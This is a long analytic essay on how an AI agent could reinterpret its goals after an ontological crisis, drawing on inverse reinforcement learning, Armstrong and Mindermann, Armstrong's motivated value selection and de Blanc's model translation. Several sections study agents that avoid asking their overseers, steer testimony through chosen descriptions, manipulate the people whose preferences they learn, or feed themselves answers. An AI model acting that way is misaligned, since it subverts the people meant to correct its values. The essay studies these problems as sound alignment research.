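If ideal reflection determines which interpretation is correct, the answer depends on what the designers would say about carbon-14 if they knew all the physics, had heard every argument and could think for as long as they liked. Nobody can observe this directly. The agent could still explain isotopes to the designers, let them argue for a month and treat their answer as noisy evidence, since people who would eventually reach different conclusions will probably tend to say different things after a month.

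Such reflection may have more than one possible endpoint. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could stop valuing warmth, or value the motion of the particles as they used to value warmth. Their values would be consistent either way, so wanting consistency doesn't settle the choice. Arbital recommends the second option, but presents this as a claim about what they should do, not as a scientific discovery.

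An independent evaluative truth would be a fact about what is worth making that holds whatever anyone intends or would conclude. The idea sounds odd for diamonds, though perhaps less odd for how much to care about chimpanzees. Suppose it is true that only lasting diamond is worth making. The carbon-14 film would have the same mass and decay rate and produce the same current if this were false, so measuring the film gives no evidence either way. People's beliefs about what is worth making might be evidence, but only if they tend to be true.

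And if nothing makes either interpretation correct, no observation counts, because there is no answer for it to be evidence of.

### The equal-likelihood test

Some uncertainty about goals is easy to investigate. Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, describes an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he didn't. This agent is unsure of its utility function, but it can study the assassination. It knows how the correct utility function depends on the physical facts, and those facts left evidence.

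The investigation can't continue if no traces remain. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the utility function depends on how a quantum coin landed in a sealed box, and explosives have since destroyed the coin. If the agent can never find out how the coin landed, it will act from then on as though it had a single fixed utility function.

The same thing happens if the facts are all available but the agent doesn't know which of them decide. Take two complete descriptions of the world, w₁ and w₂, neither of which the agent can rule out. They match in every observable fact and differ in which interpretation is correct. Any observation e is then equally likely in both, so P(e | w₁) = P(e | w₂), and Bayes' rule gives

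P(w₁ | e) / P(w₂ | e) = P(w₁) / P(w₂)

An agent that starts out thinking w₁ twice as probable as w₂ will still think so after a thousand years of observation.

If the designers' intentions settle the matter, two worlds with the same intentions can't differ in which interpretation is correct. Similarly, Putnam holds that, given that water is H₂O, there is no possible world in which it is anything else. But he also says that people can conceive of experiences that would convince them that water isn't H₂O. An agent has to assign probabilities to whatever it can't rule out, so if it is unsure whether intentions settle the matter, it must give both worlds some probability, even if one of them is impossible.

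The test is also weaker than it looks because it fixes only the ratio within each matching pair of worlds. A cosmologist can have good evidence about galaxies too far away for anyone ever to see if she assumes that distant space resembles nearby space, even though worlds with and without those galaxies could match in every observable fact. The diamond maximiser could likewise learn from the notebook if it already assumed that correct interpretations tend to match designers' intentions. That assumption would also be a bridge principle, even though it concerns only a tendency.

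### The bridge-principle argument

The case against waiting for more evidence then goes as follows.

1. An observation changes the relative probability of two interpretations only if it is more likely on one than on the other.
2. The broad and narrow interpretations come with the same predictions, so an observation can favour one of them only with the help of a bridge principle.
3. Rival bridge principles also agree about what will happen. "Intentions decide" and "chemistry decides" are compatible with exactly the same notebooks, atoms and battery readings.
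4. An observation therefore can't favour one bridge principle over another, unless the agent assumes some further principle that connects them to what it observes.

So once the agent knows what each of its bridge principles implies, more observation won't change its probabilities. The second step is familiar from ethics. *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?* (2020) points out that an observation O easily counts against a moral claim M for someone who already accepts "if O, then M is false". But that person is only applying logic to a belief they already had. The harder question is whether O could count against M without such a belief.

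Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the principle that the designers' intent decides and 0.4 to the principle that chemical role decides. It knows that carbon-14 plays the chemical role of carbon. It hasn't yet read the designers' notes, and thinks they are equally likely to include or exclude carbon-14.

| What the agent knows | Probability that carbon-14 counts if intent decides | Probability that it counts if chemical role decides | Overall probability |
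|---|---|---|---|
| The chemistry | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 |
| The chemistry, and that intent excludes carbon-14 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| The same, and every other observable fact | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Reading the notes raises the agent's expected utility by 10. In the earlier choice between processes, the carbon-14 process was worth 100 if carbon-14 counts and 0 if it doesn't, while the carbon-12 process was worth 60 either way. At a probability of 0.7 that carbon-14 counts, the agent would pick the carbon-14 process, for an expected utility of 70. If it reads the notes first, it will either become certain that carbon-14 counts and get 100, or lower its probability to 0.4 and pick the carbon-12 process for 60, which gives an average of 80.

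After that the probability stays at 0.4. Even if the agent measured the half-life to twenty decimal places or read every email the designers sent, neither principle would become more probable. Learning which principle is right would still be worth another 16, because the agent would get 100 with probability 0.4 and 60 with probability 0.6, which averages 76 instead of 60. An agent that considered only that gain might decide to wait for the answer, but no experiment would provide it.

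The fourth step of the argument allows a further principle, such as "the right bridge principle is the one most designers would endorse". The agent could then poll designers. But it would need a reason to accept the further principle over its rivals, and the same argument applies to that choice.

All learning depends on assumptions like this. A cosmologist assumes that distant space resembles nearby space, and she didn't learn that from distant space either. But when an assumption about the world is wrong, someone can usually notice. A physicist who believes that gravity is weaker on Tuesdays can discover her mistake by dropping a cup on a Tuesday. An agent with the wrong bridge principle fills its warehouse with the wrong isotope and never sees anything it didn't expect.

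### Evidence from how people use words

A more specific reply is that bridge principles are partly claims about meaning, which researchers can study. If people turn out to apply the word "diamond" by chemical role, that seems to support the chemical principle. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) similarly recommends testing theories of reference against how people use words instead of against their intuitions about what words refer to.

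The results so far don't favour a single principle. Tobia, Newman and Knobe ran four experiments on Twin Earth cases in *Water is and is not H2O*. People tended to agree that the liquid is water in one sense, and also that in another sense it is not truly water at all. According to Haukioja's *Reports from Twin Earth*, ordinary speakers go by both appearance and underlying nature, and their judgements come in degrees, depending on how similar a new sample is to familiar ones. By that standard carbon-14 diamond might be mostly diamond, which neither of the agent's interpretations allows. Tobia and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether such intuitions bear on what words refer to.

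Chemists once faced a question close to the agent's when they had to decide whether Radium G, now called lead-206, was lead. In 1913 Frederick Soddy reported that some substances, including Radium G, differed in atomic weight but were chemically inseparable. He predicted that substances like Radium G should be "lead", but in the same paper he reported his colleague Alexander Russell's view that it was a different element that chemists couldn't separate from lead. Schloeder finds that chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade, with no sign of a debate over what "lead" meant. He infers that the old meaning had left the question open, and finds it hard to say what data could have answered it. If the old meaning had made one answer true, chemists who chose the other for convenience would have been redefining a word to get rid of an inconvenient fact.

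Hendry draws the opposite conclusion about the names of elements, for the same reasons that applied to Lavoisier. He and Schloeder don't quite agree about the history either. Hendry describes a prolonged debate over a 1923 proposal by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry to redefine "element" in the light of isotopes. In the 1930s the chemist Ida Noddack still wanted to replace the periodic table with a system of some 260 isotope-elements. Historians could presumably work out how much chemists argued, and about what. But a long argument might mean that the old meaning was unsettled, or that it was settled and some chemists had it wrong. Deciding between these requires a theory of what fixes meaning, which is what Schloeder and Hendry disagree about.

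Even a complete theory of the word "diamond" wouldn't settle what the agent's goal is, because the goal needn't follow the word. If the International Union voted to stop calling carbon-14 "carbon", the agent would have a reason to make less of it only if common usage decides what its goal is, which is one more bridge principle. Suppose the agent moves 0.1 of its probability from intent to common usage. A survey would then leave the probability that carbon-14 counts at either 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the result. So evidence about words can change the agent's probabilities to the extent that the agent already gives usage some weight. In this example the survey still isn't worth waiting for, because the agent picks the carbon-12 process either way. Usage would need a weight of more than 0.2 before a survey could change the choice.

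### Evidence about who tends to be right

The most serious challenge to the argument concerns how people form beliefs about bridge principles. In *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, Sinhababu (2022) proposes a three-step method. The first step is to identify the mental processes that produce beliefs. The second is to measure how often each process produces true beliefs, using questions whose answers can be checked without moral assumptions. The third is to use the result to set one's confidence in the moral beliefs it produces. For example, wishful thinking is unreliable about sport, investments and love, so a moral belief that comes from it probably isn't true either.

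This could change what the diamond maximiser should do. Suppose that careful argument gets the right answer 80% of the time on questions that people can check, and that it leads the designers to conclude that chemical role decides. If careful argument is equally reliable on this question, the probability of that principle rises from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. The carbon-14 process is then worth 73, and the agent should switch to it.

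On whether the 80% carries over, Sinhababu compares the method to Galileo's telescope, which people had tested on ships and towers before anyone could check what it showed near Jupiter. Astronomers who trusted it anyway got good results. In 1676, for example, Ole Rømer used observations of one of Jupiter's moons to estimate the speed of light to within 30% of the modern figure. Sinhababu argues that reliability depends on the process and the conditions, such as distance and brightness, and not on the subject matter.

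The comparison is weaker for bridge principles than for moons. Light from Jupiter enters a telescope just as light from a ship does, and spacecraft eventually confirmed what astronomers saw. Nobody has described a similar route from a true bridge principle to a designer's belief in it, and no later observation could check the result. The philosopher Selim Berker, whom Sinhababu quotes, objects that arguments of this general kind either rest on a bad inference or quietly rely on normative intuitions. The step from 80% on checkable questions to 80% on bridge principles seems open to that objection, since an agent that doubts the step won't find an observation to settle the matter.

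Sinhababu's other way of measuring reliability requires less, because the agent doesn't need to know which view is true. If a process leads half the designers to say that only intent decides and the other half to say that only chemical role does, at least half of them are wrong. The agent can discover this disagreement by asking them. If its 0.6 came from trusting the designers' first reactions, and those reactions change with the order of the questions, it should trust the 0.6 less. The example can therefore keep the 0.4 fixed only if the agent's probabilities for its bridge principles don't rest on anyone's reliability. Where they do, the agent can learn that its confidence was misplaced, although it can't learn from the disagreement alone which principle to favour instead.

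## What behaviour and testimony can reveal about values

Suppose the diamond maximiser has settled on the bridge principle that whatever its designers want decides whether carbon-14 counts. It still has to find out what they want. It can watch them or ask them, and either could give it information that physics experiments could not. How much it can learn this way depends on what it assumes about how people's wants lead to their actions and answers.

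Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is a field of machine learning that tries to infer values from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action, and searches for the policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field alongside dynamic discrete choice, its older counterpart in economics. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

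### Watching people in more than one environment

Behaviour in a single environment usually fits many reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds.

*Representational ambiguity* comes from the choice of units. Someone whose rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves the same in every possible environment as someone whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents, but it means an agent can't use behaviour to find the common scale it needs to compare interpretations.

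*Experimental ambiguity* arises when the environment gives people no occasion to show what they prefer. For example, suppose a designer can work at either of two benches, one for carbon-12 diamond and one for carbon-14 diamond. Ignoring units, her reward function has only three possible forms: (1, 0) if she prefers the carbon-12 bench, (0, 1) if she prefers the carbon-14 bench, and (0, 0) if she doesn't care. She has two actions, and the environment determines where they lead.

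| Environment | Designer with rewards (1, 0) | Designer with rewards (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions lead to the carbon-12 bench | Takes either action | Takes either action |
| One action stays, the other switches benches | Ends up at the carbon-12 bench | Ends up at the carbon-14 bench |

Years of watching her in the first environment would not separate the two reward functions, but a minute in the second would. (Indifference remains possible, because someone who doesn't care might do anything.)

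Amin and Singh use this stay-or-switch test to find a person's best and worst states. They then have her choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst. If she is indifferent between a third bench and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best one, the third bench is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One environment can test many states at once, so for d states and a margin of error ε, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε).

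Amin and Singh acknowledge that no real experimenter can rearrange the world so freely, so they also study one who can only move the walls of a maze. In one maze, someone always takes the shortest path to square x. She might care only about x, or she might also like square y, but less. If she goes to y in another maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, she likes y too, and the distances roughly indicate how much.

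Later work has made the limits of a single environment precise. Rawat and Rust set out the standard result for people whose choices are noisy but favour better actions. If a reward function r(s, a) fits someone's behaviour, then so does

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

for any function h. Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and β is the weight she puts on the next period relative to the present one. The extra terms pay her a bonus for entering a state and charge her the same amount when she leaves, so no plan gains from them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general ones.

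One reward function that fits a designer's behaviour rewards each action according to how often she takes it. Suppose she nearly always presses a green button that opens a vault of carbon-12 diamond. She may want what is in the vault, or she may just enjoy pressing green buttons. If someone swaps the wires so that a red button opens the vault, the two explanations predict that she will press different buttons. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments is enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments.

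*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to determine the reward function an agent needs in another. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the next environment. Their learner first tries each available environment, then picks the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. They prove that the loss from acting on its estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n over n rounds. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The problem remains with several players, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to recover a reward function that preserves how the players respond to one another.

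These proofs assume that people choose almost optimally, or at least that the learner knows how noisy their choices are. Many also assume that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is false in an ontological crisis. The diamond maximiser's designers chose their samples using a world model without neutrons, so their choices can't show what they would have done if they had known about isotopes.

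Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much an unknown world model can hide. They imagine observers watching a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how well each works on ordinary patients, and the observers know what it is trying to achieve. They want to predict what it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Two world models fit everything the observers have seen. For the new patients, one implies that the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%, while the other implies 80% and 40%. The observers therefore can't tell which treatment the AI would pick. (In other cases, Bellot and colleagues prove, behaviour does rule out some choices.)

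The diamond maximiser could avoid this problem by teaching its designers nuclear physics, giving them labelled samples of each isotope and watching what they make. If the designers choose well according to their own values, their choices should show whether they want carbon-14 diamond.

### When people may be making mistakes

A man who loses every game of chess to his daughter may be a bad player who is trying to win, or he may be losing on purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning usually excludes one of these explanations by assuming that he is a good player, or that his mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption.

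They give the observer everything that watching could provide. It knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, so it can already predict what she would do in any situation. Her policy comes from a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and blunders:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the agent's policy π and wants to infer its reward function R. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives. The behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. New environments can't help either, because π already covers every situation the observer could arrange.

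Bayes' rule doesn't get the observer any further. To update its probabilities for reward functions, it needs to know how likely the policy is under each one:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The right-hand side has no value until the observer supplies P(p), its prior probabilities for planners.

A small example shows how much depends on that prior. Suppose a designer who knows all the physics chooses the carbon-12 process over the carbon-14 process. The agent initially considers her equally likely to prefer either. It assigns probability q to a planner that gets her what she wants and 1 − q to one that gets her the opposite. After seeing her choice, its probability that she prefers carbon-12 is exactly q. If q is 0.8, her choice is as informative as the 80% signal in the earlier example, and if q is 0.5, it provides no evidence about her preference. The independent 60% signals added up, but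 a thousand more choices by this designer would leave the probability at q, because the same planner produces them all.

Could the agent at least limit the damage? If R is the true reward function, the regret of the agent's own policy σ is the reward it misses by not following the best policy for R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues:

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ · max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

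Whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour would give it at least half the maximum possible regret. For example, if an agent must choose once between two processes, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −1, picking the wrong one gives a regret of 2. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever process is better, and no other way of choosing has a lower worst-case expected regret.

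### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach on pairs of planners and reward functions, and find that several absurd pairs are very simple. They measure a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

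| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants to do |
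| The sensible planner with its goal reversed | The sensible reward function with its sign reversed | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is bad at getting it |

You can compute the policy from any pair that fits the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The first three pairs come close to that minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy takes a million bits to describe, an absurd pair adds 200, and the sensible pair adds 50,000 because it also records her biases. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so it would give the sensible pair almost no probability.

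Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is so much longer. They support this by pointing to the amount of detail in human error. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and their answers may depend on the order of the questions.

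The sign-reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is wrong. Adding two minus signs turns the sensible pair into its reverse, so the two have nearly the same length and a simplicity prior barely distinguishes them. An agent that adopted the reversed reading would work against what its designers wanted. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but choosing that language would already assume that the sensible pair is correct.

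Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as someone's values or mistakes. Observation alone can't supply these premises. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A normative assumption connects behaviour to values, as a bridge principle connects facts to interpretations.

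### How much has to be assumed

People make judgements like this all the time, and often agree about them. Most observers would say that the man at the chessboard either wants to win or is letting his daughter win, and they could usually tell which from a few more facts. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, and they hope that a few weak ones, combined with enough data, would suffice. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives an example so ordinary that people rarely state it: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and this is not a good thing.

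Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They assume only that her average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. They prove that an observer can then learn which action is best for her by copying what she did last, but that no method can guarantee to recover her whole reward function from this assumption.

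The diamond maximiser would then know which process a designer prefers, but not whether she thinks the other is worthless or almost as good. This would matter if the agent later had to weigh her preference against some disadvantage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues can also recover the strength of preferences, but only by assuming that the designer is more likely to choose better actions, with probabilities given by an exact formula, and that her estimates of the rewards become accurate over time.

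Even the weak assumption is normative. It excludes the planner that always gets the agent the opposite of what she wants, because the loss of someone who persistently chose the worse process would never shrink. Few people would object to that exclusion, but the assumption is harder to defend for an addict, or for someone who puts off the same task for thirty years.

Another approach is to learn how people make mistakes from cases in which their goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) responds to Armstrong and Mindermann's result by learning from examples that pair behaviour with a known reward function. A known goal can also help researchers estimate beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, then estimated what the servers believed about their chances with each type of serve.

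The assumption seems safe in tennis, but somebody had to decide that winning was the goal, and Gorman and Armstrong point out that such labelled examples are normative assumptions. The diamond maximiser would also have to assume that its designers make the same kinds of mistakes about isotopes as they do in the cases with known goals. If that is wrong, the fit may not reveal the error. Rawat and Rust note that a model with a false assumption about rewards can match behaviour perfectly and still predict the wrong choices in a new environment.

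### Looking inside the head

Two people with the same policy can have different brains, so brain data could add information that no amount of observing their behaviour would. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they show their cards.

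Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and calling makes sense under both. But someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because the estimate was high or low.

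This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the procedure stand for. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, Alice's mind is a short program whose variables are named for what they represent. A brain has no such labels, and finding out which pattern of activity stands for "my chance of winning" requires translating from one model to another. To interpret its own goal, the agent would therefore have to solve a similar problem for Alice.

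### Taking people's word for it

Asking someone what they prefer seems more direct than inferring it from their behaviour. According to *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), if two possible worlds would leave the same record of someone's past but call for different actions, any method based only on that record is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A longer record doesn't help, but a reliable statement of the person's preferences can.

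Speaking is also an action, so a complete policy already includes every answer a designer would give to every question, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to those answers as well as to her other actions. A designer who says "I want carbon-12" may be reliably reporting what she wants or systematically misreporting it. Her answer is useful as evidence because we assume that people mostly know what they want and mostly tell the truth about it.

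*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in a statistical model. Several experts of unknown reliability each say which of two outcomes is better. An expert with negative reliability tends to name the worse one. The probability of each answer depends only on the expert's reliability multiplied by the difference in reward between the outcomes, so reversing the sign of every reliability and every reward difference would leave the probabilities unchanged. But if the experts' comparisons overlap enough, knowing that one expert is honest would settle the sign of every expert's reliability, so the agent may need to assume very little.

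When people's words and actions disagree, neither is automatically reliable. Gorman and Armstrong describe how Netflix based a competition on viewers' DVD ratings, then found that what people watched was more useful for its business. They also cite a study of web users who clicked more because they couldn't find what they wanted, so a system that treated those clicks as preferences would have made the site worse.

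In their own simulation, a recommendation system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each video has some features that she values and others that exploit her weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. A system that knew both her values and her weaknesses, and tried to keep her watching, got her to finish about 77% of the videos it chose, but left her on average 2.4 points worse off than if she had done something else. A system that chose the video she would value most got her to finish only about 46%, but left her about 3 points better off. The simulation stipulates which features are weaknesses, so it can't show how common they are, but it does show that an agent could predict someone's behaviour very well and still serve her badly.

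### Finding the designers

If honest testimony is available, the diamond maximiser can ask its designers whether carbon-14 counts. It first has to restate "designer" in terms of its new world model, because that term also comes from the old one.

"Designers" could mean the people who wrote the agent's code, the people who now have authority over it, or whatever sends it text through a particular cable. These were probably the same when the agent was built, so nothing in its training would have distinguished them. If the company later changed owners, the people with authority over the agent might no longer be the people who wrote its code. The cable interpretation is dangerous because the agent could satisfy it by typing the answers itself.

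The agent can't find out who its designers are by asking, because it would first need to know whom to ask. If the original team and the new owners both claim to be the designers, their claims don't help. A description by cause, such as "whoever brought about my code", may be easier to carry over to a new model of the world than a description by material, because the new model still contains causes. But this description is too broad, since the code's causes also include the designers' parents and the factory that made the computer.

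Often the agent won't need to know for certain who its designers are. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 to the original team being its designers and 0.2 to the new owners. The team says carbon-14 doesn't count, and the owners say it does. The carbon-14 process, worth 100 if carbon-14 counts and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 20, compared with 60 for the carbon-12 process. The agent should choose the carbon-12 process unless its probability for the owners rises above 0.6. If both groups gave the same answer, it wouldn't matter who the designers were.

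Once the agent has found the right people, it has to tell them what carbon-14 is before they can say whether they want it. "It behaves just like ordinary carbon" and "it slowly turns into nitrogen" are both fair descriptions, but they may lead to different answers. Because the agent chooses which description to use, it can influence the evidence it receives.

### When the evidence changes the values

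An agent with this kind of influence may have a reason to use it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the example of an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can either bake one cake or kill three people, and before acting it can ask its programmers which goal is correct. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is the correct goal, and each death is worth 1 if killing is.

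| How the agent evaluates its options | Ask first | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, undecided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have when it acts | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have, when it can predict the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 1. In the first row, it knows that asking would lead it to produce one cake or three deaths, with equal chances, but it mistakenly counts each result at half value because it is undecided now. Asking therefore looks worse than acting at once. In the second row, it correctly counts each result at full value in the case where the agent would choose that result, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. This is the ordinary value of information, and the agent asks.

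The third row is more troubling. The agent has worked out that its programmers will say "cake", but its design changes its values only when it hears them say so. If it asks, it will value only cake and produce one, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its mixed values and expects 1.5 from three deaths, so it avoids asking. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would be eager to hear the answer and might even give something up to get it.

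To remedy this, Armstrong requires that no action can change the agent's expected future probability that a goal is correct, a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. An agent that can predict the answer "cake" must then already favour cake, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. The rule resembles the averaging condition that separated learning from other changes of mind.

The rule also has to hold conditionally on every other fact. Suppose the agent can make either three of one product or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which product is the easy one, but it will find out before acting. If it learns nothing about its values, it will make three of the easy product, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now suppose it knows that its programmers would say "the right goal is the hard one". Hearing this would leave the probability of each goal at 0.5, as the simple rule requires,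 but the agent would then make one of the hard product, for a utility of 1. So it would still rather not hear it. The conditional rule prevents this by requiring the agent to believe already that whichever product is hard is the right one.

Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the conditional rule in general. He offers a cruder design that compensates the agent for a change of goal. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, it receives the utility it would have expected from keeping u, minus the utility it now expects from v. It pursues u until the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But it also gains nothing by learning what its goal should be, so it has no reason of its own to wait for an answer. It would sacrifice any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain in what it values now.

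Gorman and Armstrong report later work showing that the problem extends to algorithms that learn their objectives while pursuing them, because these algorithms can have incentives to manipulate the learning. An agent can also change the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows someone a manipulative advertisement, sees her buy the product and concludes that she likes it. She may now want the product and be acting sensibly, or she may want what she always wanted and the advertisement has overridden her judgement. Her behaviour fits both theories equally well. Which is right depends on what counts as her values, so the agent needs a normative assumption to tell whether it has learned her preferences or replaced them.

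Some researchers treat people's preferences as part of the world that an AI system acts on. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) discusses a model of this kind by Carroll and colleagues, in which a system's actions can change the reward function it is supposed to serve. The system then needs an assumption about whether a person's earlier or later preferences count. One cautious rule avoids this choice by allowing only plans that are at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, and in realistic cases it may often be the only option that does.

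## When the concepts of an old world model carry over to a new one

Perhaps the diamond maximiser can work out what its old goal means in its new model without watching or asking anyone, by comparing how its old and new models of the same world behave. If there were only one sensible way to match the two models, the old goal would have only one sensible meaning in the new one.

### Making each model simulate the other

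De Blanc proposes a way to find the translation map from the structure of the two models alone. He uses small models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. The old and new models have the same possible actions and signals.

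The map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then an average of the old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

De Blanc wants φ to depend on how the states behave, not on their labels. If the two models differ only in their labels, φ should match the labels up, and if they differ slightly in structure, φ should come close to doing so. To achieve this, he adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and requires that each model can simulate the other. If φ translates a new state into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and ψ translates that prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should produce the right signals.

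He measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log₂(p/q)

If p and q are the same, the divergence is zero. If p makes an outcome certain and q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. If q rules out something that p allows, it is infinite. De Blanc treats each model's own tables as true and the translated tables as approximations, adding up the divergences for every starting state. He then looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

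Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

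De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end maps cleanly to the old one because the agent can see when it is there. If φ sent the new right end to an interior square, the old model would predict "neither end" where the agent is certain to see the right end, and the divergence would be infinite. The translated goal is therefore to stand on the fifth square. De Blanc notes that someone could conceivably prefer the fourth, since the corridor is longer than expected, but his map gives that square a utility of 0.

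Now suppose the agent's goal had been to stand on the second square from the left. The same map gives the five new squares utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the middle square is worth about half as much as the second. Walking up and down won't change the 0.503 or help the agent find out whether the middle square really counts, because the agent already knows both models fully, including where every step leads and what it will see on every square.

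That number comes from the middle square's resemblance to two old ones. It looks like a probability, but the agent is not unsure of any fact about the corridor. The middle square is two steps from each end, while the old second square was two steps from the right end and the old third square was two steps from the left. Reversing both corridors swaps these two old squares and leaves de Blanc's total the same, so a map with 0.496 and 0.503 swapped would score exactly as well.

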